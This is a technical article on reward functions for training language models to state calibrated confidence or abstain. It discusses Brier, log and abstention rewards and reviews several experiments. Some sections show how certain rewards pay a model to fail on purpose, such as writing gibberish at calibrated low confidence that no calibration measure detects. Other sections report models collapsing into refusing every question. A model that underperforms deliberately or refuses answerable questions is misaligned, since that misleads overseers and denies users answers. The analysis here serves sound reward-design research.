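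The doubled Brier reward and the log reward each have a second, lower critical value, below which a right answer earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. At confidence c, a right answer earns f(c) − g(c) more than a wrong one. For the doubled Brier reward this difference is 4c − 1, so the critical value is 25%. For the log reward, the critical value is about 26.9%.

At success rates between 25% and 50%, the doubled Brier reward can reinforce either answering or giving up. Suppose a model makes only sincere attempts at a question, with 40% confidence and a 40% success rate. Right answers earn 0.28 and wrong ones −0.32, so training reinforces the right ones. But a reply of "Unknown, confidence 0%" would earn 0, more than the −0.08 average for sincere attempts. Once the model samples such a reply, training tends to make it more common. Two runs with the same reward could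 therefore end differently because only one happened to sample this reply early on.

Under the Brier score alone, a right answer given with confidence c earns 2c − 1 more than a wrong one. A model that begins by claiming 90% confidence in everything therefore earns 0.8 more for a right answer. On a hard question, a wrong answer starts to earn more only after training has brought the stated confidence below 50%. Accuracy might hold up at first and fall later, after calibration has improved.

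### The theorem for correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward never makes failure the better choice for an honest model. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right.
- Among answers with honestly stated confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

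The proof covers a wider family of rewards, which pay w points for a right answer and subtract a penalty S. Let S(c, 1) be the penalty for a right answer at confidence c and S(c, 0) the penalty for a wrong one. An honest attempt is worth

V(p) = wp − p S(p, 1) − (1 − p) S(p, 0).

A small rise in p has two effects. It makes the right outcome more likely, and it moves the honest report. The second effect changes the expected reward by nothing to first order, because under a proper rule the report is already at its best value. Only the first effect remains, and the slope of V is

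V′(p) = w − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

Greater accuracy never lowers the reward as long as S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most w for every p. The reward for correctness must be at least as large as the largest extra penalty that a right answer can incur compared with a wrong answer at the same confidence. The last line of the printed derivation omits w, but the paper's stated condition includes it.

For the Brier score, this extra penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. Its maximum is 1, at p = 0, so a one-point reward for correctness is just enough to offset it. Doubling the Brier term raises the maximum to 2, which one point can't offset. For the log score, the extra penalty is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at p = 1% and 6.9 at p = 0.1%. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness can offset it at every p.

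The general formula for the Brier score with w points for correctness is

V(p) = wp − p(1 − p) = p[p − (1 − w)],

so failure pays whenever p is below 1 − w. With w = 0, that is every uncertain question. Doubling the Brier term has the same effect as halving w, because multiplying a whole reward by a constant doesn't change which behaviour earns most. Setting w = 0.5 gives the threshold of 0.5 again.

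Damani and colleagues also describe a remedy that keeps the plain Brier score. The developer first trains the model for accuracy, then applies the Brier reward only to the part of the reply that discusses and states the confidence, so the reward cannot directly reinforce the words of a deliberately wrong answer. In their experiment, this preserved accuracy but improved calibration less than the combined reward did.

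### General conditions

The reward for being right need not be a fixed number of points. It can vary with confidence, and Tan and colleagues work out which pairs of functions f and g are safe in this wider class. They ask for three properties:

- **Propriety.** For any chance of success p, stating confidence p gives the highest expected reward.
- **Monotone rewards.** Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
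- **Best effort.** V(p) rises with p, so a better chance of success always earns more.

The strict version of the definition requires all three conditions to hold without ties. A weak version allows ties, so it admits the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which never rewards failure but doesn't reward honest confidence either.

Propriety fixes the ratio between the slopes of f and g, because at the honest report the expected gain from stating slightly higher confidence must equal the expected loss. If the true chance of success is 80%, for example, g must fall four times as fast as f rises.

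The second property is redundant because, as Tan and colleagues show, every proper reward with smooth f and g already has monotone rewards, at least in the weak sense. Monotone rewards are still useful in practice because models usually state confidence in whole percentages. With monotone rewards, the best available report is always one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. A model with a 73.4% chance of being correct would do best to state 73% or 74%.

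The third property can be checked at zero confidence alone. Under a proper rule, the slope of V at p is f(p) − g(p). As confidence rises, f rises and g falls, so this difference is smallest at zero confidence. If a right answer stated with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one stated with zero confidence, greater accuracy never lowers the reward. The Brier score alone fails the check because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Correctness plus Brier just passes because both earn 0.

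The best-effort property requires that V never fall as the success rate rises, even where an honest attempt would still earn more than total failure. Tan and colleagues justify this strictness with a mixing argument. Suppose a model's best possible success rate on a question is b, and V is higher at some lower rate p. The model can make a real attempt with probability p/b, write gibberish the rest of the time, and state confidence p in every case. It is right with probability (p/b) × b = p, so it earns V(p), which is more than its best effort would earn.

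Under the doubled Brier reward, a model facing a question with b = 0.4 could make a real attempt one time in eight, write gibberish otherwise, and always state 5% confidence. It would earn −0.045 on average, compared with −0.08 for honest effort. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, so no calibration measure would reveal the problem. Stating 40% on real attempts and 0% on gibberish would raise the average to −0.01, and always writing gibberish at 0% would raise it to 0.

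A model can use such a strategy selectively, because the doubled Brier reward gives it a reason to fail on questions below the threshold and to try on the rest. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might even rise during training, because gains on easier questions could hide deliberate failures on harder ones.

These results define p as the chance that the grader will mark the answer right, and they assume that every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. When a question has no answer, a model can honestly reply "there is not enough information" with high confidence if the grader accepts that reply as right, but the honest confidence is zero if the grader counts it as wrong. Tan and colleagues leave open which treatment is better.

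Some designers may want a model to give up when it is unlikely to be right, for instance where a wrong guess could spread a falsehood. With the Brier score, setting w = 0.8 gives a higher reward for giving up than for an honest attempt when p is below 20%. Tan and colleagues give a more general construction, which subtracts constants from f and g so that V decreases until p reaches a chosen value and increases after that. With the Brier score, giving up completely still earns a higher reward than an honest attempt until p reaches twice the chosen value, so a designer who wants a threshold of 20% should place the turning point at 10%.

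### Every safe reward is a sum of abstention rules

The second remedy introduced earlier, penalizing wrong answers but not abstentions, is closely related to these confidence rewards. For an abstention threshold t, it gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues average this reward over many thresholds to produce a reward for stated confidence.

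We can picture this as a population of users with different tolerances for error. A user with a threshold of 0.9 wants an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers every user whose threshold is below 0.7 and abstains for everyone else. Its reward is the total over all users.

Wu and colleagues show that thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 give exactly correctness plus Brier, provided the rewards at each threshold are rescaled so that right and wrong answers always differ by the same amount. A right answer then scores 2(1 − t) from a user with threshold t, and a wrong answer scores −2t. At 70% confidence, a right answer scores a total of 0.91 from the users it serves and a wrong one −0.49, which match the correctness plus Brier values of 1 − 0.3² and −0.7².

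The picture also shows why this reward never favors failure. Stating zero confidence means abstaining for every user, which gives a reward of zero. An honest attempt answers only for users whose threshold t is below p, and each of them adds a positive amount, 2(p − t), on average. Summing these amounts from t = 0 to t = p gives p², the value found earlier.

Tan and colleagues prove that, at least for smooth f and g, a reward meets their weak conditions exactly when it is a weighted sum of abstention rules, with no negative weights, plus an offset. The offset is one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, and the constant for right answers must be at least as large. The right-or-wrong reward consists entirely of offset, while correctness plus Brier has none. The Brier score alone equals correctness plus Brier minus one point for each right answer, so it fails the conditions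 because its offset is smaller for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Clipping

The log score becomes usable if a designer limits how extreme the stated confidence can be. Suppose the reward treats any confidence below 1% as 1% and any above 99% as 99%. The log penalty for a right answer can then exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most ln 99, or about 4.6.

Clipping at this level does not remove the incentive to fail if a correct answer still earns only one point, because at 1% confidence a right answer would score about 3.6 points less than a wrong one. The designer must also raise the reward for correctness to at least 4.6 points or, equivalently, multiply the log term by no more than about 0.22.

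Tan and colleagues combine the two steps. They multiply the log term by 1/ln 202, about 0.19, so that a right answer scores at least as high as a wrong one at every confidence above 1/203. Their models state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The reward formula converts that number to a probability, with 0 becoming 1/202, so the model cannot report a confidence low enough for a wrong answer to score higher than a right one.

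Clipping a reward in the wrong place removes useful incentives. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a Brier reward that stayed constant for all confidence below the abstention threshold, where a system using that threshold would withhold its answer anyway. Because a report of 10% earned the same reward as one just below the threshold, training stopped lowering reports once they reached the threshold, and the learned confidence stayed there. The resulting system did no better than with the full Brier score in any setting tested, and sometimes did worse. The clipped rule was still proper, since honest reporting remained one of the best policies, but it was no longer strictly proper, since other reports could earn the same expected reward.

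### Leaning towards overconfidence or underconfidence

A proper reward gives the honest report the highest expected value, but it can penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. This matters when a model can't calibrate itself perfectly because its capacity is limited or training stops short of the optimum. With correctness plus Brier, stating confidence c when the true probability of being correct is p lowers the expected reward by (c − p)², so overstating confidence by 20 points lowers it as much as understating confidence by 20 points.

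Tan and colleagues construct a range of safe rewards that penalize either overconfidence or underconfidence more heavily. The most cautious is a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). It behaves like half of the combined Brier reward at low confidence and like the log score near certainty. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. A model unsure of its accuracy therefore does better to err on the low side.

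Rewards at the other end penalize overclaiming less than underclaiming. Tan and colleagues call this family Overconfidence-k, and its rewards lean more towards the right-or-wrong reward as k increases. With k = 4, the penalties for the same two errors are 0.018 for overclaiming and 0.024 for underclaiming.

The asymmetry depends on how users' thresholds are distributed. A model that states 90% when the truth is 70% answers users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, who would have preferred no answer. If it states 50%, it withholds the answer from users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, who would have wanted it. Giving more weight to users with high thresholds increases the penalty for overclaiming, while giving more weight to those with low thresholds increases the penalty for underclaiming. The hybrid weights every threshold equally without rescaling the payoffs. The penalty for a wrong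 answer is then 1 at a threshold of 0.5 but 99 at a threshold of 0.99, so users with the highest thresholds have the most influence on the reward when confidence is near 100%.

### How much correctness should count

One point for correctness is enough to satisfy the theorem, but Che and colleagues argue for more. They consider the Brier score with w points for a right answer, and ask how the expected reward changes as accuracy improves while the stated confidence stays at c. The rate is

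w − 1 + 2c.

With a correctness weight of w = 0, the rate at which expected reward changes with accuracy is negative whenever confidence is below 50%, so the model earns more reward by getting worse at hard questions and honestly reporting lower confidence. With w = 1, the rate is 2c, where c is the stated confidence, so it is zero for a model that states zero confidence. With any w above 1, the rate is always positive. Changing w doesn't change which stated confidence earns the most reward, because the correctness term doesn't depend on stated confidence. Che and colleagues used w = 2 in their training runs, but they read confidence from the model's internal state with a linear predictor and did not test confidence stated in words.

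Keeping a model from getting stuck at exactly 0% confidence is a weaker reason to set w above 1 than it first appears. If the model never answers correctly, there are no right answers to reinforce, whatever w is. If it sometimes answers correctly while stating 0%, the Brier term pushes its confidence up, which restores the reward for accuracy.

Overconfidence gives a stronger reason. The theorem compares failure with honest attempts, but many models start training with confidence far above their accuracy. Under correctness plus Brier, an attempt with stated confidence c has an expected reward of

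2pc − c² = c(2p − c),

which is negative whenever c is more than twice p. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time averages −0.27, so it would earn more by giving up. With w = 2, the same attempt averages 0.03. The larger weight doesn't remove the problem entirely, since giving up would still pay at 90% confidence if p were below about 0.29. This is arithmetic from the formula, and it describes a temporary risk, because lowering the stated confidence to 30% would earn more than giving up. The models that Damani and colleagues trained with w = 1 began very overconfident and did not collapse.

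*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools such as web search, points out that under correctness plus Brier, the lowest reward for a right answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one. This might make training sensitive to the mix of questions, so the paper tests two changes. One multiplies the Brier term by 1/3, which is equivalent to w = 3 apart from the overall scale. The other guarantees at least 1 point for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, as correctness plus Brier also does when w = 2.

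### Effort on hard questions

A formula that never rewards failure may still give a model little incentive to try. Suppose longer reasoning would raise a model's chance of answering a hard question correctly from 0.05 to 0.10. Under correctness plus Brier, the expected reward for an honest attempt would rise from 0.05² = 0.0025 to 0.10² = 0.01, a gain of 0.0075. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the gain would be 0.05, almost seven times as large. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a training experiment.

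On easy questions, correctness plus Brier rewards improvement more than the right-or-wrong reward does. Raising the chance of being right from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 0.0875 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under the right-or-wrong reward. The slope of p² is 2p, so an improvement adds more than it would under the right-or-wrong reward when p is above 50%, and less when p is below 50%. In terms of the population of users, an answer with a 5% chance of being right interests only the few users who would accept a 5% chance.

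This could lead a model to save its effort for easy questions without failing on purpose. Suppose the developer also subtracts 0.01 from the reward for longer reasoning. On the hard question, the extra reasoning adds 0.0075 to the expected reward but incurs the 0.01 penalty, so the best policy is to skip it and honestly report 5%. The extra reasoning would be worthwhile under the right-or-wrong reward, where it adds 0.05, or with w = 2, where it adds 0.0575.

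The weak incentive also appears when training compares individual samples. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times, states 5% confidence each time, and gets one answer right. Under correctness plus Brier, the right answer earns 0.0975 and each wrong one earns −0.0025, a difference of 0.1. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the difference is 1. Training therefore reinforces the rare success only a tenth as strongly, unless it divides by the group's standard deviation. That division restores the full strength because it rescales every group to the same spread, but it is also what makes models overconfident. Damani and colleagues leave it out, as do Tan and colleagues.

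Choosing a reward therefore involves a trade-off between effort on hard questions and honest confidence. The following table, also calculated from the formulas, puts each reward on a common scale where a right answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | Gain from raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 | Cost of stating 90% when the truth is 70% | Cost of stating 50% when the truth is 70% |
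|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Correctness (w = 2) plus Brier, halved | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness (w = 1) plus Brier | 0.0075 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.004 | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Raising w from 1 to 2 halves the relative penalty for a miscalibrated report but nearly quadruples the reward for progress on the hard question. The hybrid penalizes overclaiming most heavily and rewards that progress least, giving about half as much as correctness plus Brier.

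## Experiments that reward saying "I don't know"

A designer can also set the abstention threshold by varying the reward for "I don't know" instead of the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" earns r. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering pays when 2p − 1 is above r, or

p > (1 + r)/2.

Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore give thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A reward of r sets the same threshold as a penalty of λ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). If training finds the best policy, raising r should add abstentions only where the model's chance of being right lies between the old threshold and the new one. In some experiments, the model comes close to this. In others it barely responds to r, and in a few it ends up refusing every question.

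### Varying the abstention reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The model could consult retrieved documents. The table gives percentages of test questions.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0 | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
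| r = −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| r = 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so about 63% of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. That share lies between the two thresholds, as it should. A user who minds an error as much as they value a right answer would find the r = 0.5 model too cautious, but the reward trains it to be that cautious.

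Raising r from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions by 8.6 points and reduced right answers by only 1.1 points, or 13% of the extra abstentions. At r = −0.5, abstaining scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is below 25%, so the model trained with that reward was probably still guessing too much. It averages 0.23 points per question under that reward, and the r = 0 model would average 0.25. These comparisons are rough because they use net differences between separately trained models.

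Wei and colleagues prefer r = 0 because it gives the best "truthfulness", which they define as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score is the same as the r = 0 reward, so the model trained on it should score highest. Their results on hard questions are better evidence that the model abstains on the right questions. On a subset where almost no method produced a right answer, the r = 0 model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the remaining 15.5%. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

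*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrained the method at the same three values of r but did not reproduce the response to r. It used three models and three sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points, even though the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.75. In the ninth, coverage rose when it should have fallen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 38.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts, at r = −0.5 and 45.5% at r = 0.5.

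Zhang and colleagues also compared these models with a simpler system, in which the original model answers everything and a separate confidence estimator withholds the doubtful answers. Both systems answered the same share of questions. When the estimator checked whether repeated answers agreed in meaning, 84.6% of the questions it withheld were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.3% for the r = 0 models. The trained models were no better at choosing when to abstain, but they still made fewer errors, mainly because training had improved their answers.

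### Small models and medical questions

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep with two smaller models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| r | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
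|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Neither model abstained at r = −0.5. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, which is exactly the threshold, so on average guessing scores at least as well as abstaining.

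Granite's complete refusal at r = 0.3 is harder to judge. Refusing everything earns 0.30 per question. The Granite model trained at r = 0 would have earned about 0.32 under the same reward by answering a fifth of the questions, but the test is too small to distinguish the two scores.

On open-ended mathematics problems, an abstention reward of −0.25 had no visible effect. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, so training rarely sampled an abstention to reinforce. After training, the model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

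Jha and colleagues then added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, training the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong. This fixed the shortage of abstentions but damaged the model. After reinforcement learning at r = −0.95, where almost any guess is worth making, it got only 25.2% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 49.6% for the original. At r = 0 it abstained on 96.1% and got 1.9% right. The weakened model had reason to abstain often, since one that is right about a quarter of the time loses points at r = 0 by answering everything. The supervised stage had probably done much of the harm before the abstention reward was applied.

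### Raising the penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, kept the abstention reward at 0 and varied the penalty λ for a wrong answer, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained one set of models on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and another on competition mathematics from the MATH benchmark. The table again gives percentages.

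| Task and penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, λ = 0 | 0 | 84 | about 15 | near 0 |
| Puzzles, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 77.5 | at most 3 | 19.5 |
| Puzzles, λ = 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MATH, λ = 0 | 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | near 0 |
| MATH, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| MATH, λ = 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

On MATH, the model's caution closely follows the incentive set by the designer's choice of penalty. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, right answers fell by 24.7 points and wrong ones by 3.5, so about 88% of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. These refusals still raised the average score at λ = 10, where answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 91%. Under that penalty, the cautious model averages 0.35 points per problem, while the λ = 1 model would average 0.25. If an error loses the user only one point, the λ = 1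 model does better, averaging 0.81 to the cautious model's 0.60.

The puzzle model trained at λ = 20 refused every puzzle and earned 0. The model trained at λ = 10 answered many puzzles and was right more than 99% of the time, so it would have averaged 0.56 under the λ = 20 penalty. Training at λ = 20 therefore missed a policy that would have earned a much higher reward.

Around step 80 of training, the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while the model still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to abstain, but it may also have come close to ending up like the λ = 20 model.

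Whether a model abstains in these experiments depends on the particular attempt as well as the question. When the researchers let the λ = 1 puzzle model try again after each "I don't know", up to 64 tries in all, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model therefore solved about four in five of the puzzles it had first abandoned. Its first refusals may still have been reasonable, because a line of reasoning that has got stuck may have little chance of producing a right answer, even if a fresh start would probably succeed.

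### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to train one model that adjusts to the penalty stated in its instructions. Wu and colleagues call this goal behavioural calibration. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

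The resulting model's refusal and error rates hardly changed with the stated threshold t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it was still overconfident at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The shape of the penalty may also have contributed, because t/(1 − t) reaches 99 at t = 0.99 and has no finite average over the whole range. A model that hasn't learned to adjust to t is trained against that average penalty, so its safest policy is to refuse.

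Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with penalties drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Their model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better, which suggests that much of the variation in penalties acted as noise during training.

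Wu and colleagues got much better results by having the model state its confidence and letting a program withhold answers below a threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, their 4-billion-parameter model got 39.5% right when it answered everything, compared with 36.1% for a version trained on correctness alone. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79. With the threshold set at 50% confidence, the program released a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of problems. It therefore released wrong answers on at most 22% of problems, down from 60.5% with no withholding.

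### How refusal takes over

Che and colleagues offer an explanation for models that end up refusing everything. They study a model that chooses between answering and abstaining, under a penalty λ and the usual constraint that keeps a model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose λ = 4.5, so the threshold is 0.82. Half the questions are easy for the model, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225 per question. Refusing everything earns 0, and answering everything averages −1.475. This average loss from answering everything is the first ingredient.

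The second is that questions share one decision mechanism. In the extreme case, a single number v sets the probability of answering any question at

P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

Training changes v in proportion to

P(1 − P) × (−1.475),

so v falls. The losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model becomes less likely to answer either kind. If each question had its own v, the easy ones would rise and the hard ones fall, and Che and colleagues prove that no collapse would occur. A real model can tell questions apart to some extent. But if it does so weakly at first, the common push towards refusal can win before the model has learned the difference.

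The third ingredient is that the model either answers or abstains, which brings in the factor P(1 − P), where P is the probability that it answers. This factor is about 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time, 0.01 at 1%, and 0.0001 at 0.01%. A model that almost never answers produces almost no right answers for training to reinforce, so the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

The restraint ought to help here. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and multiplied by a strength β. If the original model had v = v₀, the full update is proportional to

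P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the average score from answering. The second term in the brackets pulls v back towards v₀, but the same vanishing factor multiplies it. The reward gradient and the pull towards the original model therefore fade together.

The KL penalty isn't large enough to make total refusal unattractive either. For a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, the penalty for refusing everything is β times ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. Developers typically set β between 0.001 and 0.05, so the penalty is at most 0.11 points, while total refusal in the example gains 1.3 points over the starting policy. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, so the model would keep answering some questions, but standard training doesn't use that version.

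The average reward climbs towards 0, as it might in a successful run. It rises quickly from −1.3, and then the gap to 0 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. Only the coverage shows that the model now answers few questions. The model can still recover, because the answers it does give favour the easy questions, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how much it must sharpen its distinction between easy and hard questions.

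### How group normalization erases the penalty

When answers become rare, GRPO adds a separate distortion by cancelling out the size of the penalty. Suppose eight samples contain seven abstentions, worth 0 each, and one wrong answer, worth −λ. The group average is −λ/8, so the wrong answer is 7λ/8 below it. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation, λ√7/8, gives −√7, or about −2.6. Because λ cancels out, a penalty of 9 discourages the answer exactly as much as a penalty of 1. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.6 by the same calculation.

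The average training signal for answering is therefore proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which changes sign at p = 0.5 whatever penalty the designer chose. With λ = 4.5, training would encourage the model to answer questions with a success rate between 50% and 82%, even though it should abstain on them under the stated rule. An abstention reward r between −1 and 1 cancels in the same way.

The distortion applies only while a typical group contains at most one answer. Once answers are more common, the size of the penalty matters again and pushes the model back towards refusing these questions. The two effects balance at roughly one answer per group, so the number of samples per question determines the abstention rate. Some training systems discard groups in which every sample earns the same reward and draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent the collapse, because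 the discarded groups contributed no reward update anyway.

### The collapse in live models

To test the mechanism, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on short factual questions. They mixed questions it usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering everything lost points. The model's first token had to be a marker for answering or one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability of each. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to rule it out as a cause of any collapse.

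On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell in all three runs, from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still produce the correct answers when the researchers forced it to answer. Over 256 forced attempts per question, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training.

A control experiment showed that losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. The researchers removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and left everything else unchanged, including the KL penalty on those questions and the random numbers. The median probability of answering then stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs.

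The measured gradients also matched the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the KL penalty gradient was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward gradient at the same step was 108.

In the one run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the model also collapsed, although it started out more cautious and answered only about half of the questions it could get right. By step 10 it had stopped answering, and its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It partly recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still left many answerable questions unanswered. The smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

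Total reward rose because refusing the hard questions stopped the losses, but it would have risen further if the model had kept answering the easy ones, so these refusals are not an exploit. The problem comes from how training searches for a policy, as does the overconfidence that GRPO's normalization produces.

As a remedy, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question in training, reward it for reporting its confidence accurately as well as for being correct, and apply the threshold only afterwards. On the same mix of questions, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The larger model finished with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. In these runs, they read the confidence from inside the model rather than from its words. Mohamadi and colleagues did compare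 their method with stated confidence on MATH, and found that direct abstention training scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty.

### Why other models kept answering

If abstention rewards can destroy coverage in ten steps, the success of Wei and colleagues needs explaining. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also trained with rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and avoided runaway refusal. They added an adjustment that favours abstention when most of a group's attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. The adjustment leaves the threshold at 0.5.

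Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because both methods use λ = 1, the one penalty that group normalization leaves unchanged. They also note that the collapse occurs only if answering every training question would lose points, which may not be the case when the data is curated or the model can consult retrieved documents. When it is the case, they add, a rising average reward is not evidence that training is going well.

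The other experiments provide a rough check on the second point. For each one, the table estimates the reward a model would get by answering every question, based on the test results of a comparable model that rarely or never abstained.

| Experiment | Answering everything | Refusing everything | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents, r = 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 24% |
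| Qwen-3-4B, medical questions, r = 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 41% |
| Granite, medical questions, r = −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.25 | 7% |
| Granite, medical questions, r = 0 | −0.06 | 0 | 78% |
| Granite, medical questions, r = 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Logic puzzles, λ = 20 | −2.36 | 0 | 100% |
| MATH, λ = 10 | −0.25 | 0 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without documents, r = 0 | −0.29 | 0 | 66% |

Refusal took over only where answering everything would have earned less than refusing everything, as the theory requires. The last two rows show that this condition isn't enough. Qwen2.5-7B, also tested by Wei and colleagues, still answered a third of the questions and got 74% of those right.

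Perhaps those models could already tell easy questions from hard ones well enough to avoid being pushed the same way on all of them. The way they abstain may matter too. Che and colleagues made their models choose whether to abstain with the first token, before any reasoning. A model that reasons first can base its decision on whether it found an answer, which varies from question to question. Che and colleagues did not test abstention after reasoning, so it is unknown how often the collapse would occur in ordinary training.

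### The KnowRL reproduction

Ordinary training can end in refusal, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found when they tried to reproduce a method called KnowRL in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. KnowRL rewards a right answer with +2, a wrong one with −1 and a refusal with +1, and adds further terms for format and factual reasoning. The model has a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning, which KnowRL's developers consider necessary for stability.

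KnowRL's released code used a learning rate ten times the one in the published paper, so the researchers tried both. The table shows the percentage of refusals at three points in training.

| Run | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage, published settings | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No supervised stage, published settings | 7.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
| No supervised stage, released settings | 65.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
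| Supervised stage, released settings | 0.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |

Skipping the supervised stage led to collapse at both learning rates, and including it did not help at the higher rate. Amatya and colleagues also found a bug that excluded part of the model's reasoning from the factuality reward, but fixing it didn't prevent the collapse. The supervised stage may work partly by leaving fewer refusals for reinforcement learning to reinforce. In one test, it cut them from 22.7% to 3.7%.

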